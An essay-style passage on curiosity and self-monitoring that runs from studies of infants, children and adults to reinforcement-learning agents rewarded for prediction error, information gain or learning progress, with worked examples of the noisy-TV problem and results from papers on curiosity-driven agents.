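Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider gave the 20-month-olds mentioned earlier a way to decline a test. Proust describes the design as similar to one that Goupil and Kouider used in another study. An experimenter hides a toy in one of two opaque boxes and draws a curtain in front of them. After a delay that varies from trial to trial, the curtain opens and the child points to a box. The toddlers could also ask a caregiver for help. They did so when they could not remember where the toy was, using this option to avoid choices that were too difficult.

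A first-order theorist can treat the request as another question about the world. The toddler's state has the content "where is the toy?", and she has learned that adults tend to produce toys. Carruthers and Williams find similar behaviour in younger infants. A 10-month-old who has seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will later bang it on a surface, while one who has seen it hang in mid-air will drop it repeatedly. The first infant seems to be asking whether the object is solid, and the second whether it floats. Carruthers and Williams add that nobody credits infants of this age with metacognition.

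Proust credits it to infants who are barely older. In that study, Goupil and Kouider gave the two boxes to infants of 12 and 18 months, with the toy secretly out of reach in a pocket inside the box, so they could measure how long each infant would search after pointing. Proust argues that if the strength of the infant's memory explains the searching, search time should depend only on the delay. If the infant is monitoring its decision, search time should also depend on whether it pointed to the correct box. Delay and correctness interacted, which she takes to support monitoring.

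This seems less decisive than she suggests. Memories can differ in strength even after the same delay, and a stronger memory would make an infant both more likely to be right and more willing to keep searching.

Studies of older children show more clearly that monitoring does not depend on thinking about one's own mind. Three-year-olds can skip trials adaptively, and their skill at this is unrelated to how well they understand false beliefs. In another study, children of three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces when they had answered correctly. They apparently had a usable signal of their own accuracy before they could report it.

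### What would separate the two readings

Carruthers and Williams propose a test in which human adults look for information while either rating their confidence in something or doing an equally difficult task unrelated to confidence. If seeking information draws on metacognition, rating confidence should interfere with it more than the other task does, but they predict that both will interfere equally.

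Carruthers and Williams also describe an experiment they ran with Nicholson and others on autistic and non-autistic adults. Everyone did a skipping task like the monkeys' and a task in which they reported their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic group did as well as the others at skipping but worse at reporting confidence, and only the confidence reports were related to people's ability to work out what others are thinking. This is good evidence that the skipping task does not require self-awareness. It is much weaker evidence against procedural metacognition, because Proust already holds that the two forms of metacognition are different. The proposed interference test has the same limitation. Carruthers and Williams admit that there could be two separate capacities, but see little reason to believe it.

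They also argue from evolution. If monkeys had metacognition, our ancestors would have had it for a very long time, and because humans depend so heavily on learning, selection should have made us very good at it. But human metacognition is only weakly accurate and develops late. This evidence mostly concerns metacognition that people can report, however, and a rough signal of uncertainty might be useful without ever becoming precise.

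A better test would keep the stimulus, the stakes and the memory the same and change only the animal's monitoring. If this changed when the animal looked, declined or asked for help, monitoring must partly control those behaviors. The experiments on the prefrontal cortex come closest to this test. To apply it to curiosity, an experimenter would have to offer information that brought the animal no reward.

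The theoretical gap may be smaller than the argument suggests. Proust predicted that the questioning states Carruthers proposes might turn out to be a form of procedural metacognition once he explained what triggers and adjusts them. His later theory largely confirms her prediction, since it includes an "innocently" metacognitive signal of ignorance.

### Adults who almost know

Human adults can report both how curious they are and how close they feel to an answer. Metcalfe and colleagues argue that people are most curious about things they feel they almost know, a range the researchers call the region of proximal learning. In their account, someone who meets a question first gathers the relevant information she has. If it is enough, she answers and her curiosity does not rise. If not, she judges whether she is close enough to the answer to make continuing worthwhile. She gives up or her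 mind wanders if the answer seems far away, but if it seems close, she becomes more curious, pays more attention and keeps looking.

Theories of curiosity differ on when people are most curious. If curiosity grew with uncertainty, people would be most curious when they knew least. On Loewenstein's view, as Metcalfe and colleagues interpret it, curiosity rises with a little knowledge and then falls as the gap in knowledge closes. The region of proximal learning theory implies that curiosity keeps rising until just before people know the answer.

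Some of the best evidence comes from the feeling that a word is on the tip of the tongue. People were about twice as likely to want to see an answer when they had this feeling, and this held even if they had already given the correct answer. They later remembered 75% of the answers they saw in this state, compared with 52% of the others. Mind wandering also fits this evidence, since among students learning Spanish words, novices' minds wandered during the hard words and experts' during the easy ones.

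*Curiosity* (Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues, 2023) reports ten experiments with general knowledge questions. People lost nearly all their curiosity after learning that they were right, but became more curious after learning that they were wrong, especially if they had been confident. When people received no feedback, they were more curious about confident wrong answers than about right answers given with the same confidence. The researchers found this four times.

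Reported confidence was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Suppose someone says with confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia. "Canberra" may be partly active in her memory, and the competition between the two names might make her curious without lowering her stated confidence. This would resemble what happens in Carruthers's chimpanzee when neither male seems sure to win. Her curiosity would then depend on a signal about her own processing that her explicit judgment only partly reflects.

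Metcalfe and colleagues conclude that epistemic curiosity is a metacognitive feeling. If they were right, there could be no curiosity without self-monitoring. Their results support the weaker claim that self-monitoring affects what people are curious about, how curious they are, and when they stop. It could do this without being part of curiosity, just as the smell of a bakery can make someone hungry for bread without smelling being part of hunger. A correlation between feeling close to an answer and wanting it would appear whether self-monitoring is part of curiosity or only influences it.

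Removing the monitoring would show whether it only steers curiosity or constitutes it. If it only steers curiosity, people without it would still want to find things out, but they would waste time on things they already knew or could not understand. If it constitutes curiosity, they would stop wanting to find things out. In *Adaptive Curiosity About Metacognitive Ability*, Recht, Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that some forms of uncertainty can drive a search for information without any metacognition. They also note that the metacognitive failures found with some psychiatric symptoms do not always disrupt information seeking. This evidence favours the view that monitoring only steers curiosity, although not every search for information is curiosity.

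Carruthers and Williams mention more direct evidence from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied a brain network that motivates rats and cats to explore. When people receive electrical stimulation in what seem to be parts of this network, they most often report intense interest and a sense that something very interesting is happening or about to happen. They feel this without being shown anything in particular that they don't know, so the motivation can apparently arise without a judgment of ignorance, though one could fairly object that interest in nothing in particular is not yet curiosity.

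### Curiosity about oneself

People can also be curious about their own self-monitoring. Recht and colleagues analysed data from 105 participants in three experiments. On each trial, participants saw a grid of small striped patches for two seconds and turned a line to match the patches' average tilt, earning up to 100 points for accuracy. After every two trials, they chose which of the two answers to keep for points. They could then ask for either answer's score, ask whether they had kept the better one, or ask for nothing.

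Participants could learn how many points they had earned only from the scores. Even so, in every experiment they asked whether they had kept the better answer at least 36% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among the four options. In the two experiments with bonuses for good performance, but not in the one without, they asked this more often when they had kept the worse answer. People varied widely, with some interested mostly in their scores and others mostly in their choices.

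Recht and colleagues suggest that this curiosity comes from a drive to improve one's self-model. A more modest explanation is that participants just wanted to know which answer was better. They also lost little by giving up the scores, because they saw their total every 20 trials. The extra requests after bad choices are harder to explain this way, since they suggest that people had some sense of when their own confidence was unreliable. But even if participants were curious about their own minds, this curiosity requires self-representation only because it is about the self, much as curiosity about volcanoes requires representing volcanoes.

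People are not very good at predicting their own curiosity. When Metcalfe and colleagues surveyed people about the tip-of-the-tongue state, only 25% expected it to increase their urge to find the answer, while 39% expected to look for an answer most when they were certain they didn't know it. In *Metacognition of curiosity*, Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023) asked 579 participants across six experiments to predict how often they would seek out information that was no use to them. Participants sought it more often than they had predicted, and changes in circumstances, such as what the information cost, did not consistently alter this tendency to underestimate.

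These mistakes show that curiosity can strongly affect what adults do even when they lack an accurate idea of how it works or how strong it will be. They do not show that curious people fail to monitor what they know, because predicting how curious one will be is different from noticing that one does not know something.

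## Machines rewarded for what surprises them

Nobody can take the self-monitoring out of an adult to see whether her curiosity survives, but an engineer can leave it out of a machine from the start. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity, which date from 1990 and 1991. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, Schmidhuber first used prediction error directly as an intrinsic reward. The agent's world-model predicts the next observation, the agent acts, and its reward is the size of the mistake. In the simplest case:

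reward = (what happened − what the model predicted)²

The agent learns to prefer actions whose results its model predicts poorly. As the model improves, those results become predictable, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on to something else. This reward formula produces something like both "curiosity" and "boredom", two words Schmidhuber put in the title of a 1991 paper. The formula compares an observation with a prediction and has no term for the agent that made the prediction.

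### A lever and a screen

Suppose an agent can pull a lever, which always turns on a lamp, or look at a screen, which shows the result of a new toss of a fair coin. A lit lamp or heads counts as 1, and a dark lamp or tails counts as 0. For each device, the agent starts with three equally probable hypotheses: the result is always 1, it is always 0, or it is random with even odds. Its first prediction for either device is therefore 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 whatever the result.

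The first pull lights the lamp, which rules out "always 0". It also makes "always 1" twice as probable as "random", because a random device would have lit the lamp only half the time. The agent then predicts 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.83, so its squared error on the second pull is 0.03. The error falls to 0.01 on the third pull and keeps falling towards zero.

Now suppose the screen shows heads and then tails. This rules out both "always" hypotheses, so the agent correctly becomes certain that the screen is random. It predicts 0.5 from then on, the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

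If prediction error is the reward, the agent soon learns to predict the lever and then watches the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that watching such a screen adds no value of information, even though the prediction error never falls. Because the agent is gaining no information, it is hard to call it curious.

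The problem appeared almost immediately, and in 1991 Schmidhuber tried rewarding learning progress, measured as the decrease in error, instead of the error itself. Learning progress was hard to compute in large problems, so later researchers looked for other solutions.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it has to predict every pixel, its error will stay high and it will keep looking at the leaves, although they make no difference to it. They wanted an agent to predict only what it can control or what can affect it. Their method has four steps:

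1. An encoder turns each image *s* into a short list of numbers, φ(*s*), called features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task shapes the encoder, which has no reason to keep information about the leaves, because they do not help with the guess.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next image *s*′. Call this prediction φ̂(*s*′).
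4. The agent's reward is the forward model's error:

reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖²

The double bars mean adding up the squared differences between the two lists, and η is a constant that scales the reward.

The researchers tested this in a version of the game Doom with nine rooms, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learning algorithm never found it, but the same algorithm with the curiosity reward always did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs. It also succeeded from the nearer starting point when white noise filled 40% of its view. The same noise greatly worsened the performance of a version that predicted raw pixels.

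In Super Mario Bros., an agent that received no reward from the game crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only a small and increasingly predictable part of the game. It got no further because crossing one pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With features learned the same way, the agents collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that dying was no different from any other event. The agents still avoided dying, because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. A reward for prediction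 error was enough to produce behaviour that could look like concern for survival.

The method has a weakness when the agent controls the noise. If the agent has a remote control that changes the channel at random, the picture depends on its actions, so the encoder keeps the picture and the agent can go on rewarding itself by pressing the button.

### A prediction problem with a fixed answer

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the future from the prediction problem. They set up a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trained it. The target turns any image *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), which is meaningless but always the same for the same image. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent has seen. The reward is how far off the predictor is:

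reward = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

A network usually does better on examples like those it has trained on, so its error is large for unfamiliar images and small for familiar ones. The researchers checked this by training a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

This would get the agent away from the coin-toss screen, which shows only two images. Once the predictor has learned both, neither brings any reward, even if their order is unpredictable.

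The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches rooms for keys and treasure. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Agents with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without an exploration bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Even agents that received no game points found more than half of the rooms.

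An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400, far worse than one with no bonus. In these experiments the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, and this randomness acted as a noisy TV. Near the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, so it ended up going back and forth between the two.

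The successful agents also behaved oddly. Once they had collected the points they could reliably get, they kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The same reward for novelty that keeps one agent away from a familiar starting room can apparently lead another to keep returning to danger.

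An agent trained with random network distillation can still get stuck watching a noisy TV if the screen keeps showing new images, because each unfamiliar image brings more reward. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried a television and could watch it at any time. Watching television brought more intrinsic reward than any other situation measured.

### Rewarding changes in belief

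A more direct solution is to reward information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the hypotheses *h* before and after the observation:

information gain = Σ *p*after(*h*) × log₂[*p*after(*h*) / *p*before(*h*)]

If the observation leaves every probability unchanged, the gain is zero. An agent has to choose before it knows what it will see, so it needs the expected gain, averaged over the possible results. This average can be written in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain result:

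expected gain = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result if the agent knew which hypothesis was true

Before the first pull of the lever, the agent's uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit. Knowing the true hypothesis would remove all of it unless the device were random, which has a probability of 1/3. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 0.67 bits. Once the agent is certain that the screen is random, its expected gain from another toss is 1 − 1 = 0. The table lists both rewards when the screen shows heads and then tails.

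| Visit | Lever: squared error | Lever: expected gain (bits) | Screen: squared error | Screen: expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Much later | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that seeks information gain leaves the screen permanently after seeing both faces of the coin. It then goes back to the lever until it has almost nothing left to learn from that either.

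The agent can escape only if "random" is one of its hypotheses. If it could consider only fixed patterns of heads and tails, each toss would rule out some patterns and make others more probable. It might keep changing its beliefs for a very long time while learning nothing true about the screen.

Information gain also takes a lot of computation, because the agent needs a probability for each of the many ways its world might work. One approximation is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023) trace this method to a 2019 paper by Pathak and others. In front of the screen, all the models eventually predict 0.5, so the reward disappears even though none of them can predict the next toss.

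An agent that avoids the trap in theory does not necessarily explore better in practice. In the Doom maze, Pathak and colleagues compared their agent with one that Houthooft and others built in 2016 to maximise information gain. When the agents started 270 steps from the goal, Pathak's averaged a score of 100% and Houthooft's 46%. The two used different learning algorithms, however, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

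### What these agents represent about themselves

None of these agents is self-aware. Prediction error depends on the agent's own model, but nothing in the agent represents the error as its own. Similarly, a spell-checker underlines an unfamiliar word without representing itself as not knowing the word.

If any of these machines is curious, then a mechanism can produce curiosity without self-awareness. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of static, so someone who thinks curiosity requires self-awareness could fairly object that the agent seeks surprise rather than information. The objection does not apply to an agent rewarded for information gain, which stops when there is no more information to gain.

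It is harder to say whether curiosity is possible without any self-model. Pathak and colleagues' agent tracks its own actions, since its inverse model predicts which action the agent took and its encoder keeps the information that helps with this prediction. Random network distillation doesn't need to track actions, because its reward depends only on the current image. This kind of exploration therefore doesn't seem to require an agent to track its own actions.

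It is harder to rule out that the agent tracks its own uncertainty. Burda and colleagues note that its prediction error "could be seen as a quantification of uncertainty", which suggests that the agent is already monitoring itself. The best argument for this view is that the error on a given image falls as the predictor learns, although the image stays the same. Like the rat pup's ignorance signal, the error reflects a change in the learner and guides what the agent learns to do, so it counts as a self-model.

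It is a very limited one, though. The error only shapes the agent's policy during training. The agent does not use it to choose actions, so the policy can run without it. Pathak and colleagues trained a Mario agent on the first level and then ran it on the third with no further learning. It covered an average distance of 319, compared with 42 for an agent that had trained on the third level alone for much longer. (It did badly on the second level, which looks quite different.) When they switched the curiosity reward back on and let the agent keep learning on the third level, it did worse, averaging 97. It reached a point it could not get past, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it got almost no reward and its policy decayed. The agent running without the reward still explored, but it could never have become bored, so it may be better described as having a habit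 of exploring than as being curious.

Prediction error also mixes up what the agent has not learned yet with what nobody could learn. Pathak and colleagues blame the noisy-TV trap on the agent being "unaware that some parts of the state space simply cannot be modeled". Adults seem to do better, since they tend to lose interest when an answer feels out of reach. Information gain separates the learnable from the unlearnable, but to calculate it the agent needs a record of what it believes and how firmly. The machine that best fits the definition of curiosity therefore has the richest representation of its own knowledge.

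This is probably not a coincidence. A drive for information has to weaken as the agent acquires the information, so something in the agent must depend on what it has already learned. A simple count of visits to each place is enough. If such a count is a self-model, then curiosity requires a self-model almost by definition, and the requirement is so easy to meet that we learn little about minds from it.

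### Curious machines and a walking fly

Researchers have not settled on one good formula for curiosity. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, and proposes another version of learning progress to solve it. Belikov finds that each existing intrinsic reward fails in its own way, and suggests combining them so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses. He places metacognition above simple conditioning in a rough ranking of kinds of learning, and asks whether intrinsic rewards could lead to the higher kinds. If they could, a curious machine might start without self-monitoring and develop it later.

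A reward formula that works in video games may still describe animal behaviour poorly. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared 20 intrinsic rewards with the behaviour of real fruit flies. They trained a separate agent on each reward alone, in a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second, the agent chose to walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop, or groom itself.

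The comparison came from an earlier experiment on nine flies. Each fly was held by the head and walked on a floating ball in the dark while researchers recorded its brain activity. Activity in one region weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues put their trained agents on a virtual ball, set vision and smell to zero, and checked how the agents turned and whether their internal activity predicted the turns.

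Most of the curiosity rewards did badly. The real flies made 1,362 left turns and 2,424 right turns. The agent trained with Pathak and colleagues' reward made 14,997 right turns and no left turns, and the one trained with random network distillation never turned at all. Agents rewarded for disagreement between models turned only right or almost only right. The main exception was Never Give Up, which combines random network distillation with a memory of the current episode. The internal activity of the agent trained with it predicted turns with 65.4% accuracy, close to the 66.5% from the flies' brain activity.

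The best overall match was a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each training episode, the agent receives one of 50 "skills" at random, which at first are only labels. A second network tries to guess from the agent's senses which skill it is using, and the reward depends on how much probability this network gives to the right one:

reward = log *q*(skill | senses) + log 50

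The agent gets no reward when a guess is at chance level and the most when it is confident and correct, so it learns 50 ways of behaving that are easy to tell apart. Some of these skills favoured left turns and others right turns, with a spread similar to that among individual flies. The agent's internal activity predicted turns with 82.1% accuracy.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks. The raw signals from the simulated body, before the agent's network processed them, predicted turns with 79.1% accuracy. The agent also used the same skill throughout each 30-minute session, so if that skill usually made it turn left, its next turn was easy to guess. The researchers trained each method only once, so the ranking of the methods might change with another run.

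The test may also have been unfair to the curiosity rewards. The agents trained in arenas with obstacles and smells, but the researchers tested them with fixed policies in the dark, where there was very little to be curious about. An agent trained to walk towards a smell also turned only right on the ball, so turning one way is not specific to curiosity rewards. In earlier work on virtual zebrafish, Keller and others found that a reward based on a world-model predicted both behaviour and brain activity, so the best formula may depend on the species.

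DIAYN involves a simple self-model, because its second network carries information about how the agent is behaving. But the agent earns reward for behaving in distinctive ways, whether or not it learns anything about its surroundings. If something like this drives a fly on a ball in the dark, the fly is exploring without being curious.

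## A machine that predicts its own errors

An agent rewarded for prediction error normally measures the error only after it has acted. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, built one that also predicts its errors beforehand and uses the predictions to choose its actions. They call the component that makes these predictions a self-model and the whole agent "self-aware". If a separate self-model makes a machine more curious, or makes its curiosity more useful, the effect should appear in this agent.

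### Choosing what it expects to get wrong

The agent occupies a simulated square room, 10 metres across, in which objects fall, slide and collide realistically. Its body is a sphere with a forward-facing camera. It can turn, move forwards or backwards, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres. The room contains one or two plain blue objects, such as cones and cylinders. The agent receives no outside reward for its actions.

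The agent's world-model takes the images from before and after an action and infers what the action was, much like the inverse model in Pathak and colleagues' agent. If a cone slid to the left, for example, the agent probably pushed it that way. A second network, the self-model, takes the two latest images and an action that the agent might perform, and predicts how large the world-model's error will be at each of the next few steps. It learns by comparing these predictions with the world-model's actual errors.

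To choose an action, the agent samples 1,000 possible actions and gives each one a score, which is the sum of the errors that the self-model expects to follow it. The scores determine the probability of each action *a*:

probability of *a* = exp(β × score of *a*) / sum of exp(β × score) over all sampled actions

This is a Boltzmann distribution, a formula borrowed from physics. The constant β sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose the agent can only back away from a cone or push it, and the self-model predicts an error one step ahead of 0.2 for backing away and 0.8 for pushing. If β is 5, exp(5 × 0.2) is about 2.7 and exp(5 × 0.8) is about 54.6, so the agent pushes the cone with a probability of 54.6 / 57.3, or about 95%. It would push it 65% of the time if β were 1, and half the time if β were 0.

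The self-model's predictions track a change in the learner, as the rat pup's ignorance signal does. Haber and colleagues' agent also uses these predictions to choose each action, whereas the prediction error in Pathak and colleagues' agent plays no part in choosing actions.

### From moving about to playing

At first the agent behaved like one acting at random. It mostly moved itself around, and its world-model soon became good at identifying those movements. Then the error rose again, because the agent had begun to focus on the object, whose movements are harder to work out. It ended up spending 61.1% of its time with the object in view and within reach, compared with 0.40% for an agent with the same kind of world-model that acted at random. Maps of the self-model's predictions show that it guided the agent by predicting larger errors if the agent turned around when no object was in view,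 approached a distant object, or turned towards a close one.

When there were two objects, the agent eventually gathered them and played with both at once, but only if its self-model predicted its errors far enough ahead. An agent that predicted them 40 steps ahead reached this stage, and one that predicted them five steps ahead did not. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, report that 20 steps were not enough either. Predicting further ahead probably helps because bringing two objects together takes many moves that are not surprising in themselves. In that paper they call the self-model a "loss model", loss being the usual term in machine learning for a measure of error.

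The shift from self-movement to objects was not entirely spontaneous, because the researchers had partly settled which activity would count as interesting. In the room with one object, the self-model predicted only whether each error would be above or below 0.28, a threshold that Haber and colleagues tuned "for object attention". Almost all the errors that the world-model made when an object was in play were above this threshold, and almost all those it made about the agent's own movement were below it. The agent still had to discover how to find an object and keep it in view. The order of the stages does seem robust in other ways. When the researchers halved the width of the room and the agent's top speed, the same stages appeared about four times as fast.

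### What the comparisons isolate

Haber and colleagues compared five agents, including two whose visual layers they froze at random values so that the world-model could not learn to process images properly. They measured how often each agent had an object within reach and how accurately its world-model identified the force the agent had applied to an object. They also tested how well a simple classifier could tell 16 shapes apart using what the agent had learned.

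| World-model | What chooses the actions | Time with object | Force accuracy | Shape recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers actions | Self-model | 61.1% | 51.1% | 28.5% |
| Infers actions | Chance | 0.40% | 42.1% | 12.3% |
| Infers actions, vision frozen | Self-model | 47.9% | 33.1% | 22.0% |
| Infers actions, vision frozen | Chance | 0.50% | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| Predicts features of the next image | Self-model | 12.8% | 45.1% | 18.7% |

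The first two rows show that an agent that chooses actions curiously encounters objects far more often, and that its world-model learns more as a result. The agent with frozen vision also spent nearly half its time with objects, but it learned less about forces than an agent with working vision that rarely encountered objects. So seeking out errors is not enough if the world-model cannot learn from them. The last agent used the same rule for choosing actions but spent much less time with objects, so what the world-model predicts also seems to matter a great deal.

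None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the self-model, because all the curious agents used one to choose their actions and the others acted at random. The self-model may have made the difference, but another way of seeking out errors might have worked equally well. Haber and colleagues say that their agent, unlike Pathak and colleagues', has a network "representing the agent's awareness of its own internal state". But they did not put an agent without that network in the same room and reward it for the same errors. If such an agent had also spent 60% of its time with objects, it would have shown that a self-model is only one way to build a curious agent.

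There is some reason to expect this result. Many reinforcement learning agents learn to predict their future reward because this helps them improve their policy. When the reward is the agent's own prediction error, predicting future reward means predicting future error. This prediction has nearly the same content as Haber and colleagues' self-model, yet researchers do not usually call such agents self-aware. The separate self-model still has a practical advantage, because the agent can use it to compare actions it has not yet tried, and researchers can see the error it predicts for each.

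### Why progress needs a record

An agent that pursues its own errors can fall into the noisy-TV trap, and this room contains a version of this trap. If the agent presses a cone straight into the floor, the cone doesn't move, however hard it is pressed. The images don't reveal the force, so the world-model can never learn to infer it. Haber and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest adding learning progress to the agent's motivation.

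In its simplest form, this is:

learning progress = earlier error − present error

If the error from pressing the cone into the floor was 0.5 last week and is 0.5 now, the progress is zero and the agent has no reason to continue. If the error from pushing the cone sideways fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the progress is 0.2. To calculate progress, an agent needs a record of its earlier errors as well as its present error, and the self-model in the 2018 agent does not keep one.

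An agent can measure its improvement by storing either its old errors or an old copy of its model to test against the new one. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) takes the second approach and defines the reward as the old model's error minus the new model's error on the same observations. Because both models are tested on the same observations, the difference cannot come from recent observations being easier to predict.

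In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) chose to store errors. They note that existing curious robots already had one component to predict the results of their actions and another to predict the first component's errors, so the basic design of Haber and colleagues' 2018 agent is much older than the agent itself. They warn that a robot that simply pursues the largest predicted error might keep running fast into a wall, because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

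Rewarding any recent fall in error has a different weakness. Suppose a robot's error is 0.8 when it tries to grip a ball and 0.1 when it watches a lamp. If it switches from the ball to the lamp, its error falls by 0.7, although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for this would keep changing activities. To avoid this, it has to compare its current error with its past error on the same kind of activity, but it isn't told which activities are of the same kind.

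Oudeyer and colleagues' system therefore sorts the robot's experiences into regions. It starts with one region and splits any region that contains too many examples in two. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. To measure progress in a region, the system averages about 25 recent errors and compares that average with the one from 15 entries earlier. Apart from some random choices, the robot then picks the action that belongs to the region with the most progress.

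### A noisy toy and a robot dog

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds and had to predict its distance from a toy. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Others kept the toy still, so the distance depended on how the robot moved and was harder to learn to predict. A third range made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Once it could predict the result, it switched to the sounds that kept the toy still. It rarely used the sounds that made the toy move at random.

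Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot mastered the harder predictions about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose its actions at random. Random choice was better at the beginning, while the curious robot was still working on the easy sounds. Evidently, a learner that concentrates on what it is learning fastest can take longer to learn something more valuable.

They then put a real robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO, on a baby's play mat. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, bite and bash. In one run, it began with random actions and then spent a while only looking around. Next it tried biting in all directions, and then bashing, without facing the right toy. Without being rewarded for either, it later learned to bite the toy it could grip, and finally to bash the one that would swing.

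Each run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers used its recorded experience to build a simulation, which they ran 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. Only 34% of the runs followed the whole sequence from looking, through biting and bashing at nothing in particular, to biting and bashing the right toys. The system therefore has a typical order of development but doesn't always follow it. Infants vary in a similar way, and some crawl before they can sit.

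The list of errors counts as a self-model, but the robot uses it only to calculate whether its errors are falling. A woman can learn from her old school reports that her maths improved without remembering a single lesson, and the robot's list contains much less than a school report. So although the list preserves something of the robot's past, it need not be a step towards autonoetic consciousness.

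*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) later applied the same idea to richer surroundings. Its agent stands in the middle of a room and can only turn to look at things. Each quarter of the room contains different behaviour, such as a ball that never moves, one that goes back and forth, one that moves at random, or one that chases another. One ball plays peekaboo, hiding when the agent stares at it and coming out when the agent looks away. An agent rewarded for learning progress mostly watched complicated but learnable behaviour, and it acquired a better world-model than agents that used random network distillation or disagreement between models. The paper's mathematical description of the task includes the agent's own model and past experience as well as the state of the room, because what is worth watching depends on what the agent has already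 learned.

### Twenty-five thousand things to practise

Keeping a separate list of errors for each activity becomes impractical when there are thousands of activities. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using an agent built on a small language model, a neural network trained on text. The agent practises goals in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. To grow a lion, for instance, it must water a seed, feed the grown plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the lion cub. This takes at least ten actions. The researchers gave the agent 25,000 goals, each combining an instruction with a set of available objects. About 80% were impossible, often because an essential object such as water was missing, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

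MAGELLAN is the part of the system that predicts how likely the agent is to succeed at each goal. It is a separately trained version of the agent's language model, with a small network on top that turns its output into a probability. It learns from the results of recent attempts and saves 100 past versions of itself. To estimate learning progress on a goal, it takes the absolute difference between its newest and oldest versions' predictions. The agent chooses goals in proportion to their estimated progress, but picks some at random. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

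| Goal | Earlier estimate of success | Present estimate | Progress | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a rabbit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Grow a tomato | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2/3 |
| Grow a cow | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1/3 |
| Grow a lion without water | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is getting worse at growing the cow, so it goes back to that task. It doesn't spend time on the rabbit, which it has mastered, or on the lion, which it cannot grow.

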